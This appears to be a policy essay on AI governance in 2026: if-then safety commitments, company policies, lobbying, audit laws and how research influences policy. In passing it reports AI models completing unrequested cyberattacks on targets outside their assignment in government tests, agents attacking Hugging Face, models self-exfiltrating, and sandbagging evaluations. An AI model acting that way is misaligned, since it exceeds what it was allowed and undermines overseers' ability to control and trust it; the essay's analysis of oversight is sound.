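The water agency's promise to check its supplies every five years and respond to a shortfall is an if-then commitment. In AI, the trigger is usually a model reaching a dangerous level of capability.

Promises to adopt safeguards if a model proves dangerous suit people who disagree about probabilities. A sceptic who is sure that no model will ever help an amateur make a biological weapon loses little by promising strict safeguards for any model that does, apart from the cost of testing. Someone who expects such a model next year gets the safeguards when they are needed. The two need to agree only on what would count as evidence that a model has this ability.

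Mengesha describes how the leading companies have written such triggers into their safety policies. Anthropic has a series of safety levels, OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind has its own critical levels. In the policies Mengesha reviewed, the companies promised to withhold a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Events in 2026 tested these promises.

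A suspicion first triggered OpenAI's precautions. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model with limits. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

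OpenAI did better than a cynic would have predicted. It responded before it was certain, and it publicly gave its own model, Astra, its most alarming rating. Leicht worries that companies will make a model underperform on the test to avoid a trigger. That did not happen here, although the rating also advertises Astra's capabilities.

But OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had crossed the line and which safeguards were good enough, and outsiders had only two days between the rating and the first release to examine either decision. Much also depends on those safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3%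 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that the filters failed, but it makes their quality, which OpenAI judged for itself, the most important fact about the release.

Anthropic's record gives even less reason to rely on voluntary promises. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already proposed letting a developer lower its safeguards if another company passed the same threshold without them.

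A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, one of them will build the dangerous model anyway, and may be less careful. But competitors at the frontier are usually close together, so a promise that binds a company only when it has a clear lead will seldom apply. It is also most likely to lapse when competition is fierce and companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

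Anthropic has since announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it delayed a model. A sceptic could conclude that the written promise made no difference, because the company pauses only when it thinks it should. Two companies over one year are too little evidence to test that. But the record does suggest that such promises are weak before they are triggered. Anthropic withdrew its pledge at that stage rather than breaking it later, and no test of a model could have revealed that.

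The choice of triggers is another weakness. Mengesha complains that companies define triggers separately for each type of danger and keep them mostly internal. The companies have no agreed response to a hacking incident that spreads to a biology laboratory, or to a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then does nothing else.

Mengesha's remedy is a public register. An independent panel would choose a set of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Mengesha cites experiments using climate change games, in which players who all wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing when they did not know how close it was, because each doubted that the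 others would contribute. If companies could read one another's plans, each might find it easier to promise to pause if its rivals did too. Nobody has tried such a register for AI, and it would not help much if companies filed vague plans.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies could put up a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

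q × B > G

where B is the size of the bond, q is the chance that the authority can prove a breach, and G is what the company gains by carrying on. If a pause would cost a company $5 billion and the authority has an even chance of proving a breach, the bond must exceed $10 billion. Few companies would volunteer that much. If examiners inside the company raised the chance of proof to 90%, a bond of about $5.6 billion would be enough.

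## Studies of the field itself

Many proposals from AI governance researchers are never put into practice. Nobody has set up Mengesha's register, for example, and no AI company has posted a bond. Some sceptics object to the research itself, whatever they think of the risk. They say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, that the warnings serve the companies' interests, or that the research changes nothing. Researchers can test these claims because they are about how people and institutions behave, but large experiments have so far covered only the first.

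### Present harms and the competition for attention

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the Washington Post soon quoted critics who thought that people worried about extinction obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. A House of Lords committee similarly wanted policymakers to concentrate on cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, although it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to the global South, including countries such as Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

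The argument is plausible because attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a day of hearings on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software. But the argument has several steps. For each supposed effect, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts from current harms. For example, critics say that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

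In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people who read about extinction worry less about everyday harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group only about existential risk, another only about immediate harms and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

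The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, in points, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
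| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

People who read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of causing it, and if anything they also thought it was more capable of causing everyday harm. In the June experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

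Only one result favours the critics, a fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in June, when the 95% interval was roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two results. Half of the participants in May were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in June rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is far too small to support the objection but less clear than the paper's title suggests.

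Ratings also don't force participants to prioritise. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one issue has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their published conclusion relies on the ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

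Legislative records provide some evidence about whether fear of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes seven Californian bills from the previous two years that at some stage included compulsory audits of AI. Only one of them, SB 53, was about catastrophic risk. The other six dealt with companion chatbots, biased tools in health care, and software that makes important decisions about people. Present harms had evidently stayed on the agenda. But SB 53 became law in September 2025, while AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026. A critic could call this crowding out, though bills stall for many reasons and one comparison cannot show which of them applied here.

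Experts' worries are also spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. Centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) came next.

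Some writers think the two concerns support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that people should generally assume claims that one distracts from the other are false. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a reason to care about both, since the harms of present systems can make other existential risks worse. Funders may not act on that argument, but campaigners have a practical reason to. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. In their account, concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, somebody who fears extinction may do better to campaign on present harms.

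The evidence on funding is the weakest. To detect crowding out, a researcher would have to follow particular foundations and ministries over several years and count amounts as well as shares. Suppose a foundation used to give $10 million a year for work on discrimination and nothing for work on catastrophe, and now gives $12 million and $8 million. The share for discrimination has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the people who work on it have more money than before. Crowding out would mean that they received less than they otherwise would have, which no experiment with headlines can measure.

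### What the companies gain

The charge that warnings serve the companies has more support. In August 2026, a month after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing and to meet stricter security standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI. Kimura said that such rules would cost smaller developers more and could give OpenAI a "moat" against competitors. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in 2025, when it opposed state rules and told Newsom that large firms could absorb costs that young ones often could not.

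Regulation protects large AI companies from new competitors less than this argument suggests. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which excludes nearly every new company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also says that national rules should not apply to startups or small developers. Makers of open-weight models face a greater risk. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that compulsory government tests before release, which OpenAI supports, could restrict cheap Chinese models or shut them out of the American market. OpenAI would plainly benefit from that.

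Lobbying records show that AI companies care a lot about regulation, but they don't show which rules the companies obtained. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia declared $2.15 million of federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each sum was a record for the company. The total is $5.79 million, not the $7.5 million that a campaign group announced. Anthropic had declared at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), so its spending rose roughly fortyfold in three years. Meta alone spent $5.1 million in that 2023 quarter, almost as much as the three companies together in 2026.

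Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) sensibly warns that declared lobbying spending does not show that a company changed a decision, and that a topic listed on the disclosure form does not show which side the company took. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* adds that AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Such lobbying is some evidence against the simple theory that companies spread alarm to get rules. A subtler version could still be right, since a company may want its products to sound powerful but the resulting rules to be mild.

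Warnings about AI can also cost the companies money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In June the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's next model, Fable, over similar worries. Officials later lifted the limits, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report. A company that used warnings purely as advertising would risk a government believing them and restricting its models.

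Two California laws that OpenAI and Anthropic backed in 2026 show how company support can be misread. SB 813 creates a voluntary system for independent assessments of AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September, hours after OpenAI endorsed them and a month after Anthropic did. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports the endorsements under a headline suggesting that the industry got what it wanted. But when the Assembly committee considered SB 813 on 1 July, neither company was among the registered supporters, most of which were advocacy groups. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI announced its support only after both bills had passed.

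The bill had also become less generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system that a private body had certified. Under the amendments of July 2026, a court could take an audit into account but did not have to treat it as decisive. The companies may have lobbied in private, but on the public record they backed the bill late, when it gave them less than its first version had.

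The companies don't always want the same thing, either. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had backed SB 53 and OpenAI had not endorsed it. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. He also admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills it now favours, and says it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

A company's claim is weaker evidence when the company gains from making it, though the claim may still be true. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The developer would announce the ability 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because the announcement attracts customers. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise our estimate from 50% to only 60%. Suppose an outside laboratory then tests the model, and would report the ability 90% of the time if it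 were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A positive report should raise our estimate from 60% to 93%.

Anthropic had an interest in describing its model Mythos Preview as formidable. But AISI, a government body with no model to sell, ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network that no earlier model had been able to take over. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can rely on AISI's result instead.

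Independence is a matter of degree. METR relied on free access to OpenAI's models for its investigation of the July attack. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, one of those models was from the same family as a model that took part in the attack. Anthropic has proposed that governments should fund evaluators directly or pool money from several sources. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres whose contracts already restrict outside work, so that they never depend on a developer for money. Both proposals answer the charge of capture better than staying silent about the risks would.

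### Dafoe's account of how research matters

Allan Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and, according to 80,000 Hours, is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues that people look for the effect of research in the wrong place. In his model, someone such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state eventually makes an important decision about AI. Research supplies what he calls assets, which make a good decision more likely. An asset can be a technical solution, a new insight or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker trusts.

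Dafoe contrasts this with a "product model", which values research for its written answers. That model suits work on a vaccine, where everyone knows what the final product should do. He guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than its written answers. Researchers become more competent by doing the work, and they bring in people from other disciplines. The work also gives thoughtful people authority and helps to train junior staff and place them in jobs.

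Dafoe's example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and influenced the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that an arms race would follow. But nobody in 1913 could have written a usable plan. When the United States tried to arrange international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, technical details, relations with the Soviet Union and the personalities of those involved. The most serious American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, needed the technical skill of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view the diplomat Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

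A sceptic can use the same story to point out that the experts of 1946 were brilliant and had access to people in power, yet the effort failed and the arms race followed. Dafoe would presumably answer that better preparation might have improved the odds, which is reasonable but impossible to check. His 80% is also a guess by someone who was running an institute that trained such experts. And if most of the value appears years later in other people's decisions, a funder may not learn for a long time that it has wasted its money.

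Outsiders can check one prediction of Dafoe's account, that people from the field should end up working where decisions are made. Dafoe himself has, although he works for a company that the rules are supposed to restrain. His model leaves open whether he improves the company's decisions or lends it respectability.

### Outside audits, from paper to law

The idea of outside audits is a good one to trace because bills and committee papers record much of its history. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 cites a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues on how to detect discrimination by internet platforms. It also cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime and that treated Black people more harshly. Audits of algorithms therefore began with present harms, and legislators later borrowed the method for frontier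 models. This is a further reason to doubt that work on present harms competes with work on frontier models.

By 2026 California had tried many times to require AI audits, without success. Legislators removed the requirement from several bills, including SB 53, and Newsom vetoed another. Committee staff found a likely explanation in a letter from business groups. Whatever their motives, the groups identified a real gap when they complained that AI auditing had no agreed standards, no professional rules and too few resources.

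SB 813 was meant to fill this gap. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored the bill, explain the original idea in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. A public body decides what results it wants, such as a given level of safety, and private certifiers compete to write the detailed standards and check that companies meet them. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Dean Ball also helped devise the idea. Ball had argued in 2024 that governments had time to wait before regulating AI, so the idea came partly from a sceptic. An obvious weakness is that certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, so the bill let the state suspend auditors with conflicts of interest.

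In this case the idea came first, and the people who proposed it worked with those who wrote the law. Further evidence is that the bill's name for a certifier, "independent verification organization", also appears in a draft federal bill of June 2026 and in a proposal in Ohio. Two legislatures could easily decide separately to require audits, but they are very unlikely to invent the same three-word name.

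Citations are weaker evidence, since politicians choose experts who agree with them. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, his office quoted praise from Hadfield, who had helped develop the model. When Newsom signed it, McNerney's office said in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened this panel in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. The panel was already at work when the first versions of SB 813 appeared in spring 2025, and nobody can say how much credit each source deserves.

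California might have adopted something similar anyway. Legislators already wanted audits, and the bill's later amendments drew on the familiar model of accountancy. But the July attack cannot explain the bill's early progress. The Senate had passed it by 31 votes to 7, and the Assembly committee had scheduled its hearing for 1 July, more than two weeks before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack. Events may well explain the last steps, since OpenAI endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it afterwards, and he mentioned recent incidents when reporters asked him about the danger.

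The resulting law, SB 813, is modest. It does not require any developer to hire an assessor, and the state has until January 2028 to certify the first assessors. Researchers clearly influenced the law's text, but nobody yet knows whether it will change what companies do.

### The White House changes course

The strongest evidence that events matter more than research comes from Washington. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and his administration resisted new rules for more than a year. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that asked developers to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change to Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary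 Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On this evidence, one alarming model did more to change policy in eight weeks than two years of papers about testing.

The negotiations also look more like politics than scholarship. An early draft would have made the tests compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one gave the government 90 days of access. Trump abandoned a planned signing in May because he feared the order would help China catch up, and the final version cut the period to 30 days and ruled out a compulsory licence. The order may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. The same month, the government halted Anthropic's launch of Fable and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could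 use the order against companies that displease it.

But officials had earlier work to draw on in those eight weeks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government centre test their models before release, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements. Anthropic had been arguing for outside tests since March 2024. The government acted when it did because of the crisis, but the earlier work helped determine what it could do at short notice. Dafoe's model predicts roughly this, though we would also expect it if officials had simply picked the most readily available tool.

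Events and research are also harder to separate than they seem, because the event in April was a test result. Officials learned about Mythos Preview's abilities because people had looked for them, and AISI could check them because it had spent years building simulated networks. A sceptic can answer that Anthropic's security engineers would have noticed thousands of serious flaws in common software without help from governance researchers. That is probably true, but the independent check is less likely to have happened without that help.

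Computing-power thresholds show how hard it is to prove that research influenced policy. California's law uses computing power to decide which models count as frontier models, and Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* reports that its drafters admitted this was an imperfect starting point. In 2025 several researchers argued that such thresholds measure effort rather than danger. The June order does not use one, and the National Security Agency instead decides which models are covered through a classified test of hacking ability. The criticism came before this change but may not have caused it. Officials who worried about hacking would naturally measure hacking, and because the process is classified, outsiders cannot see what persuaded them. The older approach also still has supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario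 Amodei, who in June 2026 proposed compulsory tests for every model above a computing threshold.

Events had more influence than research on the accord of 29 September, which followed a summer of incidents. At the White House, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The companies promised audits before the country had set standards for auditors, so somebody still has to decide what an audit must examine and who may carry it out. Researchers had worked on both questions before the accord, and the value of the promise now depends largely on the answers.

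### Research or advocacy

Some people in AI governance accept that the risk is serious and the field's ideas are good, but think the field spends its money badly. Jason Green-Lowe, a product safety litigator who led the Center for AI Policy, argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that good policies need advocates to spread them and get them enacted. He estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate, and thinks it should have three advocates for every researcher. In his view, everybody already understands that the main problem is AI developers' bad incentives, and only political effort can change those incentives. He accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but says that most of this work is finished.

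In a discussion of the series, Green-Lowe says he would be content if people proposed five or ten times as many policies as they wrote up formally, because thinking of an idea should take little time, while drafting a law takes a lot. But he objects when general discussion takes five or ten times as long as drafting.

The series was partly an appeal for money for his own organisation, and he offers his ratio only as an estimate. If it is about right, though, it supports moving some researchers into advocacy. With three researchers to one advocate, moving a third of the researchers would double the number of advocates. Reversing the ratio, as he recommends, would mean moving two thirds of the researchers and would triple the number of advocates. The smaller shift seems much easier to justify, because each researcher who leaves is a greater loss than the last, and each new advocate probably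 adds less.

The history of SB 813 partly supports Green-Lowe. Hadfield's idea became law because Fathom sponsored a bill and supporters defended it through more than a year of repeated amendments. But the earlier Californian bills had advocates too, and their audit requirements failed at least partly because nobody could say who was qualified to do the audits, a question that more lobbying would not have answered. Green-Lowe is right that the incentives are well understood, but legislators also need to know what an inspector should inspect, and opponents quickly notice when a bill leaves this out. Advocates need research that answers these practical questions, and less that ends by calling for more discussion.

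### How to measure influence

The case for influence rests mainly on examples like SB 813, which is well documented because it succeeded. For every such bill there may be hundreds of papers that no official has opened. Mazur avoided this mistake in his study of public warnings by taking his cases from a list someone else made before the outcomes were known. A study of AI governance could do the same. Researchers would draw a random sample of proposals published in, say, 2023, follow all of them for five years, and look for their distinctive wording in bills, rules and company policies. They would also interview the drafters without telling them which proposals were in the sample, because people asked about a particular paper may politely say that it helped.

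Such a study would still not show what would have happened without the research. An experiment would be better for that. Suppose one legislator's office in ten normally proposes an audit clause in an AI bill, and a good briefing would raise this to one in five. Researchers would need about 200 offices with the briefing and 200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. American states have enough legislators for this, and the second group could have the briefing afterwards, so no office would lose anything. The result would apply only to written advice, which Dafoe thinks is the smaller part of the value.

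The larger part of his argument needs a different comparison. Fellowships that train people in AI policy turn away many applicants who are almost as good as those they accept. If the fellows later held more government positions than these rejected applicants, and other officials rated the fellows' decisions higher without knowing who had been a fellow, that would be decent evidence for his model. If the two groups did equally well, the fellowships would mostly be selecting people who would have succeeded anyway.

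Research that brings a rule forward by six months also deserves credit for those six months, even if the rule was inevitable. Six months could matter a great deal in AI, where models went from beating AISI's easier network to beating its hardened one in eight months. In the worked example with a $20 billion rule, paying for research made sense only if officials used the results at least 16% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but a well-designed study could estimate it for far less than the $2 billion cost of the research in the example.
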